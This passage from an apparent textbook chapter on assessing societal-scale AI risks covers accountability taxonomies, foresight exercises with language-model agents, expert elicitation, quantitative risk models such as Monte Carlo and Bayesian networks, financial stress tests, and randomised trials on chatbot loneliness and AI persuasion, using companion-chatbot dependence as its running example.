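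The question of who is in charge is also the basis of a classification that Andrew Critch and Stuart Russell published in 2023. They arranged societal-scale risks from AI in a tree according to who is accountable for them. Its branches end in six types:

- Many uncoordinated creators contribute to the harm, and none of them is clearly responsible.
- The creators did not expect their AI to have such a large effect.
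- They expected a large effect but thought it would be a good one.
- They knew about harmful side effects and went ahead anyway.
- Criminals use AI to do harm on purpose.
- States use AI to do harm on purpose.

Uuk and colleagues describe this taxonomy as exhaustive, in the sense that each fork in the tree divides all the remaining cases, so every risk falls under some branch. This doesn't guarantee that anyone has thought of every risk in each branch.

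Emotional dependence could belong in several places on the tree. A company might sincerely have expected its chatbot to relieve loneliness. If its own data later showed the opposite and it changed nothing, the harm would become a case of indifference. If dozens of chatbots together caused people to lose touch with their friends, responsibility would be diffuse, as with the choir in the previous section. The tree is therefore better for deciding who should act than for discovering harms. Better monitoring might have helped the company that meant well, whereas one that ignored its own data may need a penalty. Where responsibility is diffuse, a public body probably has to monitor the combined effect.

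### Foresight before the evidence exists

A new technology is easy to change, but nobody knows what effects it will have. By the time those effects are clear, people and businesses depend on the technology and changing it is difficult. This is the *Collingridge dilemma*, named after David Collingridge, who wrote *The Social Control of Technology*, and it is a reason to look for risks before there is much evidence about them. For example, a companion chatbot's designers could easily remove its memory before launch. Once millions of users have confided in it for years, removing the memory might itself cause distress.

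Foresight methods can supply some of the missing knowledge by having people imagine the future in a structured way. One of the simplest is the *Futures Wheel*, which the futurist Jerome Glenn introduced in the early 1970s. Participants write a development in the middle of a sheet of paper and ask what it would lead to. They write the answers in a ring around it, ask the same question about each answer, and usually stop after three rings. "Teenagers confide in chatbots" might lead to "teenagers confide less in each other", then to "fewer teenagers learn how to comfort a friend", and then to a generation of adults who are worse at it. The method is attractive because each step sounds reasonable, but a series of reasonable steps can still lead to a very unlikely outcome.

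Kieslich, Helberger and Diakopoulos have proposed scenario writing as a way to improve assessments of systemic risk. Ordinary people and specialists write short stories about how an AI system might affect life in the future, and researchers look for the harms in them. A story has to include particular people and circumstances, so it may bring out things that a one-line answer would omit. Someone might write about a grandmother whose family visits less because her chatbot keeps her cheerful on the phone. The story would show both the family's relief and her loss, even though she would have no complaint about the product. However, recruiting a varied group of writers and analysing their stories takes a lot of time.

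### Language models as participants

Language models can produce ideas much faster. Fröhling, Giaconia and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-Supported Foresight for AI Systemic Risks*, tested whether simulated participants could fill in a Futures Wheel. They chose four uses of AI at different stages of development:

- a companion chatbot, which was already in wide use
- a soft toy that answers children's questions about science
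- a "griefbot" that imitates a dead relative
- a "Death App", so far only a concept, that would match people who want to end their lives with providers of assisted dying

They ran the procedure 30 times for each use. Every run had six agents, which were copies of the language model GPT-4.1 mini with different attitudes to AI, from "alarmed" to "enthusiastic". Each agent worked alone through three rounds of consequences and then sorted its final ones into risks and benefits. Another model removed duplicates. The published lists contain 103 risks, 21 of them about companion chatbots. (Some of the paper's figures use a total of 110.)

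For comparison, 42 experts and 42 laypeople filled in their own wheels. In each group, 24 worked without AI and 18 could ask it for suggestions. A further 170 experts rated the agents' risks, and another 120 rated 89 risks from the human participants. None of the raters knew whether people or agents had produced the risks. For three of the uses, the table shows how often raters classed a risk as systemic and how likely they rated it on a scale from 1 to 5. The figures for people combine experts and laypeople who worked without AI.

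| AI use | Systemic, agents' risks | Systemic, people's risks | Likelihood, agents' risks | Likelihood, people's risks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toy | 86% | 68% | 3.79 | 3.71 |
| Griefbot | 78% | 52% | 3.71 | 3.12 |
| Death App | 78% | 63% | 3.79 | 3.81 |

The agents clearly did better on the systemic measure. Fröhling and colleagues also write that raters judged the risks people identified to be more likely and more severe, but their detailed figures do not support this. On average, raters judged the agents' risks to be about as likely as people's for the toy and the Death App, more likely for the griefbot, and somewhat more severe for all three. People did better on clarity. Raters thought they would need to learn much less before working with the risks people identified.

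The agents' advantage may be partly due to wording. Their instructions included a definition of a systemic consequence based on EU guidance, and the raters had a definition of systemic risk in front of them. For the toy, one of the agents' risks was "Critical thinking skills decline systemically among youth". An expert who could use AI help wrote "Children struggle to develop critical thinking". These are nearly the same worry, but the word "systemically" gives raters a strong hint that the first is systemic. Different raters also judged the two sets of risks, which could explain some of the gap.

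The list for companion chatbots is not very surprising. It includes weaker social support networks and poorer social skills in future generations, both familiar concerns. Three of its 21 entries are slightly different wordings of the prediction that mental health will get worse and burden health services, so the duplicate check missed some repeats. Fröhling and colleagues themselves describe the models' ideas as "reconfigurations of what has already been anticipated". They used a small, cheap model that is now well out of date, and a stronger one might do better.

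Seven senior specialists reviewed the lists for the toy, the griefbot and the Death App. They found the lists broad, and several said it was easier to start from a list than from a blank page. They also rejected some entries. One said of data breaches that "it's anything with AI", and another doubted that griefbots could cause a collapse of social cohesion. The specialists added 19 risks in total, including the risk that a child might tell the toy about abuse and no adult would hear of it. They also added electronic waste from discarded toys. The agents had listed no environmental risks for any of the four uses.

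### Choosing whose ideas to hear

Two members of the same team then tried to get less predictable ideas out of the models. *Small-world Networks of Agents Brainstorm AI Risks* (Zhou, Bogucka and Quercia, 2026) simulated people with different stakes in a companion chatbot, starting with a developer, designer, decision-maker, user and regulator. In each role, the model named other people who influence the chatbot or are affected by it, then repeated the process in those people's roles. This added parents, clinical pharmacists and mental health researchers.

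The agents then exchanged risks through a *small-world network*, which has close-knit groups and a few links between them. In theory each group can develop its own ideas before the links carry them elsewhere. Zhou and colleagues ranked the resulting risks by the *betweenness centrality* of the agents that had raised them, a measure of how often an agent lies on the shortest route between two others. The usual formula for agent v is

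B(v) = Σ σₛₜ(v) / σₛₜ

where σₛₜ is the number of shortest routes from agent s to agent t, σₛₜ(v) is the number of those that pass through v, and the sum covers all pairs of other agents. Suppose that a parent is the only link between four agents concerned with family life and three engineers. All 4 × 3 = 12 routes from one group to the other pass through the parent, who scores 12. An engineer who talks only to other engineers scores 0. The hope is that someone who connects two groups will notice problems that neither group would see alone.

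The risks averaged 3.48 for novelty on a five-point scale, compared with 2.32 when a single model made the list and 2.98 when several agents worked without a network. The team's other results suggest that most of these gains came from adding roles. With only the original five roles, the small-world network and the same ranking scored 2.36, barely above the single model. With the added roles, even a random network scored 3.22. The choice of roles therefore appears to have mattered more than how the team connected them, which is a useful hint for anyone planning a workshop with real people.

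The novelty scores are seriously limited because an idea could receive one only if AI practitioners had already thought of it. Zhou and colleagues had 244 risks from earlier workshops with 45 practitioners, and five experts had rated them. The team matched the agents' ideas to these risks and used the ratings of the 108 that had a match. The test therefore measured how well the agents found the less obvious ideas that people had already had. The simulated parent raised one risk with the top novelty score, unhealthy over-reliance on the chatbot at the expense of real social life. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that earlier research had documented this risk.

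They also tested their list with 40 young chatbot users, mostly from non-Western backgrounds, in 11 teams. Six teams read a list of risks from the simulated network, and five read an equally long list from the practitioners. Each team then filled in a Futures Wheel. Teams with the simulated list found 21.1 risks on average, against 15.6 for the others. Both groups averaged 5.2 immediate consequences, but teams with the simulated list found more second-order consequences (8.7 against 5.2) and third-order consequences (7.2 against 5.2). They also named more social, economic and environmental harms (5.6 against 2.4).

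This is encouraging, because the participants were real people who use chatbots and the extra ideas were about indirect effects. But there were only 11 teams, so one or two talkative ones could account for much of the gap, and the paper gives no significance test. Nobody rated the quality of the extra risks either, and it is easy to fill the outer rings of a wheel with consequences that will never happen. Zhou and colleagues say organisations should use the tool to prepare for discussions with affected people and must not submit its output to regulators in place of those people's evidence.

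### Completeness, plausibility and expert ratings

None of these methods can show that a list is complete. Fröhling and colleagues found that after about 20 runs, further runs added few new items. This suggests that the model had little left to generate under those instructions, but it doesn't show that the list covered all of society's risks. In Zhou's comparison, 136 of the practitioners' 244 risks matched nothing that the simulated agents or the simpler systems had produced, which gives a rough idea of how much a list can miss.

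Researchers could try to estimate how many risks two lists have both missed by looking at how much the lists overlap. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake in a similar way, by marking the fish from one catch and counting how many turn up in a second. If two groups each list 50 risks and 25 appear on both lists, the estimate is 50 × 50 / 25 = 100 risks in total, of which the groups have found 75 and missed 25. This assumes that the lists are independent, but experts read the same papers and language models learn from those papers, so their lists will tend to share the famous risks. The overlap will then be too large and the estimate of what is missing too small. The estimate also leaves out harms that nobody can yet imagine, because neither group could list them.

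It is just as hard to tell from a list which risks are real. Raters can weed out ideas that are vague, make no sense or are hard to believe. To judge likelihood, they also need to know how often similar things happen, and for new technology that knowledge may not exist. In Fröhling's study, raters gave the agents' risks for the toy and for the Death App the same average likelihood, 3.79, although families were already trying such toys at home and the app did not exist. Perhaps the raters imagined that the app was in use. If so, their scores reflect how naturally a consequence seems to follow, and a convincing story would score well whether or not it was true.

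Agreement among experts would be stronger evidence if they had reached it separately and from different evidence. They do not always agree, either. Two of the senior specialists assessed the agents' risks for the Death App, and one classed 58 per cent as systemic while the other classed 92 per cent. Ratings are still a sensible way to decide what to investigate first, as long as nobody treats a high score as an empirical finding.

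A better test would be to publish dated lists of predicted harms and check them a few years later against usage records, incident reports and population statistics. Testing today's language models on past events would be misleading, because their training data already includes the outcomes. Researchers could start now with products that are still rare, such as griefbots, and count how many of the predicted harms occurred and how many did not. They should also look for harms that no list predicted, since those would show what kinds of risk the methods tend to miss.

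## Expert estimates and quantitative risk models

Assessors need to estimate how likely and how severe each harm is so they can decide which to deal with first. Insurers estimate the risk of house fires by counting past fires, but most harms from AI have too short a history for that, so assessors ask experts for estimates and combine them in a mathematical model.

### Asking experts for numbers

In a *Delphi study*, experts first give their estimates separately. They then see how the others answered, and often why, and can revise their estimates in a further round. Organisers usually keep the answers anonymous so that nobody defers to the most famous person on the panel.

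*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a Delphi study in which 272 experts rated the 24 categories of the MIT AI Risk Repository over three rounds. For 18 of the 24, the panel put the probability of catastrophic harm within five years at 10 per cent or more if current trends continue. According to MIT Sloan, the university's business school, five years was near enough for grounded judgements while still allowing the study to include emerging risks.

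"Catastrophic" covered very different outcomes, such as more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses, so this is less apocalyptic than it sounds. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that cybercrime already does hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. AI could pass the financial threshold just by making existing cybercrime somewhat worse.

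The panel's figures also don't determine the overall risk to society, which depends partly on how the 18 risks are related. If each had exactly a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe and they were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or about 85 per cent. If the catastrophes always occurred together, perhaps because a single disaster would count under all 18 headings, the chance would be only 10 per cent.

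The accuracy of such estimates is hard to check. A forecaster is *calibrated* if, for example, about 10 per cent of the events they call 10 per cent likely happen. Testing this takes many forecasts with known outcomes, and five-year forecasts of catastrophe provide almost none.

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes a Forecasting Research Institute panel that is better suited to such testing. Every month the panel surveys more than 300 experts, about 60 "superforecasters" with a record of accurate predictions, and 1,400 members of the public. Many of its questions have answers that anyone can check later. The topics include AI companionship, so the panel can help predict exposure to emotional dependence. However, a forecast of how many people will use companion chatbots does not show how many will be worse off.

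Experts surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute expect AI to have large effects by 2040 but disagree widely about the speed and scale of those effects, according to *Introducing LEAP*. The institute asked about AI's impact by 2040 in its first survey, in summer 2025, and did not repeat the question until the eighth, according to *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. Repeating the question shows whether opinions are changing.

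Small differences in wording can change what an answer means. The institute had to revise its first report after a reader found a problem with a question asking panellists to predict the panel's own later judgement. An expert who is sure AI progress will be slow may still expect 20 per cent of colleagues to call it rapid, so that figure is not the probability of rapid progress.

Experts also have the usual human biases. Murphy and Matthews (2026) point out in *Making AI Risk Assessment More Objective* that people who score likelihood directly tend to stick close to the first number they hear and give memorable incidents too much weight. They recommend breaking the judgement into smaller questions that an assessor can answer with evidence. For example, an assessor would replace "How likely is a biased decision?" with questions such as whether anyone has tested for bias and how often it has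 occurred before.

### Building a risk estimate from a scenario

In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) break up a risk in a similar way, starting with a specific scenario. Their lists of attackers, targets and methods in cybersecurity could be combined in 560 ways, so they keep a small set of scenarios that are plausible, have happened before or give AI an important role. The following example and its numbers are invented to show how the method works. Suppose criminals pretend to fall in love with lonely people online and then ask them for money.

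The modellers split the expected annual loss into four factors:

R = N × A × P × D

N is the number of criminal groups, A is the number of people each group approaches in a year, P is the probability that an approach succeeds, and D is the average loss when it does. P can be split further. If one person in five replies, a quarter of those come to trust the sender, and a fifth of those pay, then P = 0.2 × 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.01.

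Next they use past cases and crime statistics to estimate the baseline, which is the risk without AI. If 500 groups each approach 200 people a year, 1 per cent of attempts succeed and the average loss is $10,000, the baseline is $10 million a year. Without a baseline, the estimate of harm from AI would include fraud that would have happened anyway.

The difficult part is estimating how much AI changes each factor, because there is little direct evidence. Murray and colleagues therefore use *benchmarks*, standard sets of tasks for testing AI systems. They show experts a task and ask what the value of a factor would be if criminals had an AI system that could reliably solve that task but nothing harder. They repeat the question for about five tasks of increasing difficulty, so they can then convert a new AI system's benchmark score into a risk estimate without interviewing experts again.

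For each factor, an expert gives the lowest plausible value, the highest, a best guess, and their confidence that the truth lies in that range. The experts then discuss their answers and revise them. The modellers fit a curve to each expert's answers. For quantities with no natural upper limit, they use a *PERT distribution*, which has the average

μ = (a + 4m + b) / 6

where a and b are the ends of the curve and m is its peak. A loss that is most likely to be $10,000, but could be anything from $5,000 to $50,000, has an average of about $15,800. The long upper tail pulls the average above the best guess, so it would be a mistake to put only best guesses into the model.

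The last step is a *Monte Carlo simulation*. A computer draws one value for each factor from that factor's curve, multiplies the values, records the loss and starts again. After thousands of runs, the modellers can see the range of possible losses and how often each size of loss occurs. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) recommends this technique, together with expert judgement, when data are scarce.

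### Why correlated inputs matter

The worst outcomes in a simulation depend heavily on whether the inputs rise together. To keep the arithmetic simple, this example replaces each curve with three values and combines N and A into the total number of attempts.

| Input with AI | Low (25% chance) | Middle (50% chance) | High (25% chance) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts per year | 100,000 | 200,000 | 400,000 |
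| Probability of success | 1% | 2% | 4% |
| Loss per victim | $5,000 | $10,000 | $20,000 |

The middle values give a loss of $40 million a year, four times the baseline. If all three inputs are high, the loss is $320 million. If the inputs are independent, the chance of that is 0.25³, or about 1.6 per cent. But a chatbot that could keep up a convincing romance for months might raise all three at once, by letting criminals approach more people, deceive more of them, and gain enough trust to ask for larger sums.

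The next table compares independent inputs with inputs that always move together. In the partly correlated case, the inputs move together in half of the runs and vary independently in the other half.

| Annual loss | Independent | Partly correlated | Fully correlated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median | $40 million | $40 million | $40 million |
| Average | $57 million | $79 million | $101 million |
| Chance of at least $160 million | 10.9% | 18.0% | 25% |
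| Chance of $320 million | 1.6% | 13.3% | 25% |

All three columns have the same estimates for each input and the same median loss, but the worst outcome is more than eight times as likely when the inputs are partly correlated as when they are independent. A report that gave only the median would not show this difference.

Murray and colleagues deal with part of this problem by drawing every value in a run from the same expert, so an expert's pessimism about one factor can carry over to the rest. But they do not model the link between the number of criminals and the probability of success, although they expect easier crimes to attract more criminals. They also say their curves capture uncertainty about averages and probably understate the risk where rare, enormous losses are possible. Both simplifications are likely to make the worst cases look too rare.

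### Results from nine cyber-attack models

The same team applied the method to nine kinds of cyber-attack. They approached 43 cybersecurity experts for a Delphi study, and nine agreed to take part. Even for a single scenario, a ransomware attack on a small or medium-sized business, each expert had to consider 50 combinations of risk factor and benchmark task, which took weeks or months.

Murray and colleagues checked whether experts gave wider ranges when their best guesses were further from the group's average. They calculated a correlation for each expert across all of that expert's estimates. A correlation of 1 would mean that the expert's range always widened as the best guess moved further from the average. The correlations were between 0.08 and 0.8 and averaged 0.38, so some experts were hardly less certain about the estimates that differed most from the group's average. Those experts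 may have been overconfident, or they may have been right. The panel disagreed more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities, which cannot go above 1. One expert's figure for attacks with AI was a third of the baseline the experts had been given, and that expert may have overlooked the baseline.

To cover all nine scenarios, the team had a language model play five different cybersecurity experts. On the ransomware scenario, the model's probability estimates were on average within 6 per cent of the human experts', but its estimates of quantities were up to 70 per cent lower. These gaps multiply, and in places the human experts' estimate of the total increase in risk was more than ten times the model's.

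In the nine models, the AI of October 2025 raised expected losses in seven scenarios and lowered them in two. The simulated experts did suggest that AI tools might hinder very skilled attackers, but the two decreases are partly an artefact of the experts giving narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the baseline. This cut off the long upper tail, which lowered the average even where the central estimate had barely moved.

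Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions, and AI has improved a great deal since October 2025. The models are more useful for finding where people disagree. Two experts who both call a risk "significant" may not notice that one means a 20 per cent increase and the other a tenfold one.

### Bayesian networks and feedback

A *Bayesian network* can represent why inputs rise together. It is a diagram in which each *node* represents something uncertain and each arrow shows that one node influences another. Each node has a probability for each combination of states of the nodes pointing to it.

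In the romance fraud example, suppose there is a 30 per cent chance that AI can keep up a convincing relationship. If it can, there is an 80 per cent chance that attempts surge and a 70 per cent chance that the success rate surges. If it cannot, the chance of each surge is 10 per cent. Overall, attempts have a 31 per cent chance of surging and the success rate a 28 per cent chance. Multiplying these figures gives an 8.7 per cent chance of both surges, but the network gives 17.5 per cent because the surges have a common cause.

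The network can also update its estimates. If police report a surge in attempts, the probability that AI can keep up a convincing relationship rises from 30 to 77 per cent. Even without a count of victims, the probability of a surge in the success rate then rises from 28 to 56 per cent.

Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, propose Bayesian networks for deciding when a risk has become intolerable. Murray and colleagues use them mainly to add up the steps of one attack, while Jackson and colleagues want to model the wider situation, including how well defenders can respond. In the fraud example, they could add a node for whether banks delay large payments to new recipients, and compare the effect of the delay with the effect of a safer chatbot. Test results, incident reports and expert judgement can all feed into the same network.

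They acknowledge that evidence on AI-enabled attacks is often missing, that security companies' reports may exaggerate threats their products address, and that someone has to keep the network, including its structure, up to date. Even a precise probability does not determine how much risk a society should tolerate.

For effects on a whole society, the most serious limit is that the arrows may not form a loop. A network with nodes x₁ to xₙ calculates the probability of any overall situation as

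P(x₁, …, xₙ) = Π P(xᵢ | parents of xᵢ)

where the parents of a node are the nodes that point to it. The calculation starts with nodes that have no parents and follows the arrows. Suppose that lonely people use chatbots more and that heavier use makes them lonelier. Loneliness is then a parent of use, and use is a parent of loneliness, so there is nowhere to start. The product may not even be a valid set of probabilities, because the probabilities of all possible situations need not add up to 1.

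Leaving a feedback loop out of a risk model can cause a large error. Suppose each extra hour with a chatbot makes people lonelier, and the added loneliness leads them to spend another 0.4 hours with it. One extra hour eventually becomes 1 + 0.4 + 0.16 + …, or about 1.7 hours. If each extra hour led to another 0.9 hours instead, one hour would become ten. Kulveit and colleagues' account of gradual disempowerment depends on this kind of feedback.

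Modellers can get around the rule by giving each variable a separate node for each month, so that loneliness in January affects use in February, which affects loneliness in March. But ten variables over a year need 120 nodes, and modellers have to estimate how they are all related.

### Open questions from an expert workshop

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reports the conclusions of a workshop with 22 experts. It covers catastrophic misuse of AI for cyber-attacks and for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and parts of the risk of losing control of AI. It leaves out questions specific to job losses and algorithmic bias.

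Even within those limits, the experts did not settle which type of model suits which risk, or how detailed a model should be. More detail means more relationships to estimate. Going from five inputs to ten raises the number of pairs that might be correlated from 10 to 45. Most current models assume no correlations, which is rarely justified, according to the paper. Most also describe one attack against fixed defences, although in practice attackers and defenders keep responding to each other.

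Any set of scenarios also leaves some out, so the total may be only a lower bound. It can still help a government choose between two safeguards, but using it as proof that a product is safe would be dangerous because the missing scenarios might be the worst ones.

The most serious problem with these models is validating them. Actuaries can compare a flood model with records of floods, but the catastrophes in AI risk models have not happened. The workshop paper suggests testing parts of a model instead. For example, researchers could compare a predicted gain in hacking ability with the results of an experiment in which novices attempt the same task with and without AI.

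The workshop also favoured using several models at once, as weather forecasters do. Two models might give different estimates of the expected damage but both rank one safeguard above another, which is enough for many decisions. That agreement would be weaker evidence if both models relied on the same experts and benchmarks. Using language models in place of experts also adds circularity, since they may have the same blind spots as the AI systems under assessment.

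Some of the disagreements were about institutions. Participants did not want the same organisation to help developers with a risk model and later audit it. Some proposed an AI counterpart to the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which combines results from independently built models, but others warned that governments and companies would press such a body to play down the risks. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) finds a similar lack of scientific consensus across the field and attributes it to the pace of technical change.

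Emotional dependence on chatbots does not fit these models well. There is no attacker, no moment when an attack succeeds, and no agreed unit for measuring the loss of a friendship. Murray and colleagues do not claim their method works for diffuse risks that build up over time. An assessor could still multiply exposure by average harm, but would need experiments and surveys to estimate that harm.

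### Starting from losses in the whole system

Scenario models estimate total risk by combining the risks from individual pathways. Financial economists have also used the opposite approach, starting with losses across the whole system and asking how they change when one institution is in trouble.

Banks often describe their own risk with *value at risk*, a loss that they expect to exceed only rarely, say in 5 per cent of weeks. The economists Tobias Adrian and Markus Brunnermeier defined *CoVaR* as the value at risk of the whole financial system, given the condition of one institution. They measure an institution's contribution to systemic risk as

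ΔCoVaR = CoVaR (institution in distress) − CoVaR (institution in its median state)

If losses across the system exceed $10 billion in 5 per cent of the weeks when a bank is in its median state, and $40 billion in 5 per cent of the weeks when it is in distress, the bank's ΔCoVaR is the difference, $30 billion. Adrian and Brunnermeier found that a bank's own value at risk did not predict its ΔCoVaR well, so checking banks one by one would miss much of what they contribute to a crisis.

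Analysts can calculate CoVaR without knowing how distress spreads. This makes it useful when the pathways are obscure, but it also means CoVaR cannot show causes. For example, a bank may be in distress because the rest of the system is already failing.

An AI version might compare how many people call crisis helplines on ordinary days and on days when a major companion chatbot is offline. Researchers would need many outages and daily national call counts. They would also have to rule out other causes, such as a power cut that both stops the chatbot and frightens people. Even then, the method would miss a slow decline in friendship, because nothing unusual would happen on any one day.

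### Stress tests and central banks

In an ordinary stress test, each bank works out whether it would survive a hypothetical crisis. A *system-wide stress test* also includes how the institutions' reactions would affect one another. The Bank of England completed one in 2024 with about 50 banks, insurers, funds and other firms. It asked them how they would respond to a sudden market shock, worked out the combined effect, and then asked them again. Some funds had counted on borrowing more from banks than the banks were willing to lend, a mismatch that no firm could have discovered from its own plans.

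That exercise was not about AI, but the Bank's Financial Policy Committee turned to the subject in April 2025. It warned that many firms could misjudge the same risks if they relied on models with a common weakness, and that AI trading systems could take similar positions and then all sell at once. (The Bank has separately warned that the share prices of AI companies may be too high, which is a risk from investing in AI rather than from using it.)

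In October 2025 the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators internationally, published a report on how to monitor AI in finance. The Board found that most authorities were at an early stage of this monitoring and lacked data and common definitions. It paid particular attention to the industry's dependence on a few AI suppliers. The report identifies what could go wrong and what to monitor, but it does not estimate how large the losses would be. In January 2026 the UK Parliament's Treasury Committee urged the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority to run stress tests specifically for AI.

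A stress test for AI across society could follow the Bank's two rounds, using a scenario in which a leading provider has to withdraw its model overnight. In the first round, five hospital groups might each plan to switch to the same rival, which has capacity for only two of them. A companion chatbot company might plan to send distressed users to a helpline that runs on the withdrawn model. Each organisation would learn of the problem with its plan before the second round and could change it.

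The organisers of such a test would need a map of who depends on which models, including indirectly through other companies' products. They would also need the authority to demand answers and an agreed way to compare harms as different as a cancelled operation and a night of panic. The Bank already supervises many of the firms it asks, but few public bodies supervise hospitals, schools and chatbot companies together.

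A stress test does not show how likely a shock is, so the organisers would still need expert estimates to decide which shocks to test. Stress tests also work best for sudden events. The organisers could ask families and companies how they would respond to ten years of growing dependence on chatbots, but the answers would be far more speculative than a fund manager's plan for next week.

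## Controlled experiments with people and with groups of AI systems

Researchers can try to measure effects that experts can otherwise only guess at, such as how much an hour a day with a chatbot changes a friendship. In a *randomised trial*, they assign people to treatments by chance. The groups then differ on average only in the treatment, so if one group does better by more than luck would explain, the treatment is the likely cause. The comparison group shows the *counterfactual*, what would have happened without the treatment. The method also works on groups of AI systems, which researchers can run many times with one detail changed.

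### Trials of chatbots and loneliness

Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*, followed 981 people who used a chatbot for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations. They measured loneliness, contact with real people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use, and detected no significant effect of the assigned conditions.

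People who used the chatbot more had consistently worse outcomes, whichever version they used. This result is only correlational, because participants chose how much to use it. Heavy use may have made them lonelier, lonelier people may have turned to the chatbot more often, or something else, such as a bad month at work, may have caused both. The trial also had no group without a chatbot, so it could only compare one kind of chatbot use with another, not show whether chatbots make people lonely.

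*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments that randomly varied a chatbot's manner. The researchers used a *steering vector*, a set of numbers added to a model's internal activity to push its behaviour in one direction. Adding the vector made the model act warm and eager for a relationship, and subtracting it made the model act cold and formal. In the main trial, 2,028 UK adults each talked to one of five versions of the chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

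At first, participants rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale, but by the twentieth conversation the gap had shrunk to 4 points. People with the relationship-seeking versions still felt sadder when conversations ended and had a stronger wish for future AI companionship, by 6 points each. Four weeks of using these versions had no detectable effect on their emotional or social health. Because participants were randomly assigned to a version, these effects come from the chatbot's manner rather than from the kind of person who likes a warm chatbot.

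Attachment was strongest at a moderate setting of 0.5, where 1 was the warmest. Kirk and colleagues also scored 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 and found that the typical 2025 model corresponded to a setting of about 0.3. Ordinary chatbots may therefore be closer to the setting that produced the most attachment than to the coldest setting.

After a month of conversations, participants could spend extra time saying goodbye to their AI, and 44 per cent did. They were about twice as likely to do so as people in a separate trial who had talked to the AI only once. People were not randomly assigned between the two trials, so the month of conversations may not explain the whole difference.

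Other trials have found that chatbots relieve loneliness. In a week-long experiment, *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024), participants felt less lonely after each daily session and were less lonely than the control group on most days. The control group's loneliness also fell, perhaps because a daily check-in from researchers feels like being cared for. A later review, *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), describes a trial in which texting a randomly assigned human peer every day reduced loneliness more than texting an AI companion. The human pairs had met briefly beforehand, so the comparison somewhat favored them. Still, the result illustrates that a chatbot's benefit depends heavily on the alternative, since it may relieve loneliness more than watching YouTube but less than texting with a stranger.

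### Taking the chatbot away

People who have never used a chatbot are hard to find in 2026 and probably unusual, so Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) recruited 625 regular ChatGPT users in the United States and paid them to stop using AI assistants, one group for two weeks and the other for a single day (*AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*). A browser extension blocked the most common services.

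Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the two-week group, a small effect roughly equal to moving from the 50th to the 46th percentile. The difference was still there two weeks after the ban ended. The two-week group also saw more people in person, but showed no detectable change in mood, wider well-being or time spent working.

These people had mostly used ChatGPT for productivity rather than company. About 84 per cent said this was their most frequent purpose, and relationships or personal reflection came up in only 3 per cent of the conversations the team collected. Some participants wrote that without AI they had asked relatives for recipes or colleagues for ideas. An assessor who looked only at companion chatbots would miss this way of losing contact with people.

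The result should be treated with some caution. Participants knew which group they were in and reported their own loneliness. In the two-week group, 86 per cent completed the main study's final survey, against 74 per cent of the one-day group, so the people who remained may have differed in ways that affected the result. Zhao and colleagues obtained similar estimates after adjusting for this. The trial also included only people who would give up AI for $40 a week, so it probably excluded the most dependent users, who are of most interest.

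### Experiments on political persuasion

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 UK adults, 19 language models and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a statement on a 100-point scale before and after talking to a model that tried to change their mind. The control group had no such conversation.

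The most persuasive of the frontier models compared, a March 2025 version of GPT-4o, moved opinions by almost 12 points more than the control condition. In an experiment with an older version, between 36 and 42 per cent of the effect remained a month later. Conversations were also more persuasive than a 200-word message from the same model.

Because Hackenburg and colleagues randomised the models' instructions, they could test what makes AI persuasive. The effect was 8.3 points when a model was simply told to be persuasive and 10.6 points when it was told to offer facts and evidence. Giving it personal information about the participant added only about 0.4 points. For some models, the team trained a second model to pick the most promising of at least 12 possible replies. This raised the effect of a small open model from about 6 points to about 9, matching a far larger commercial model. A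 regulator who monitored only the largest models could therefore miss a very persuasive one that runs on a laptop.

The evidence on model size is weaker. Each tenfold increase in training computation was associated with a gain of about 1.6 points, but researchers cannot randomise a finished model's size, and the commercial models differed in many other ways. The link between factual claims and persuasion was also partly correlational. Conversations with more checkable claims changed more minds, but the claims may not have been the cause. The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate.

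More recent experiments have compared AI with skilled people. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), AI was more persuasive than a group that included elite competitive debaters, four of them world champions. Debaters may be less persuasive in writing than in speech, but much political argument now takes place in text.

### Why individual effects do not add up

Kirk and colleagues estimate that for every 23 people who use relationship-seeking AI instead of relationship-avoiding AI, one more person develops a pattern of wanting the AI more while liking it less. This ratio applies to a country's users only if they resemble the participants, talk to the AI for as long as the participants did, and would otherwise have used relationship-avoiding AI. Under those conditions, a million users of relationship-seeking AI would mean about 43,000 extra cases.

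The effect on a whole population can depend heavily on how many people are exposed. Suppose a political chatbot moves the opinions of voters who talk to it by an average of 10 points, 40 per cent of that effect lasts until an election, and 5 per cent of voters talk to it. The average shift across all voters is 10 × 0.4 × 0.05, or 0.2 points. This calculation leaves out any effect of voters discussing the conversation with friends or of the opposing party having its own chatbot.

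Those last assumptions concern *spillovers*, the effects of one person's AI use on other people. Spillovers can reverse the conclusion of a perfectly conducted trial. Suppose 100 applicants compete for 20 jobs, and an AI tool makes each user twice as likely as a non-user to get one.

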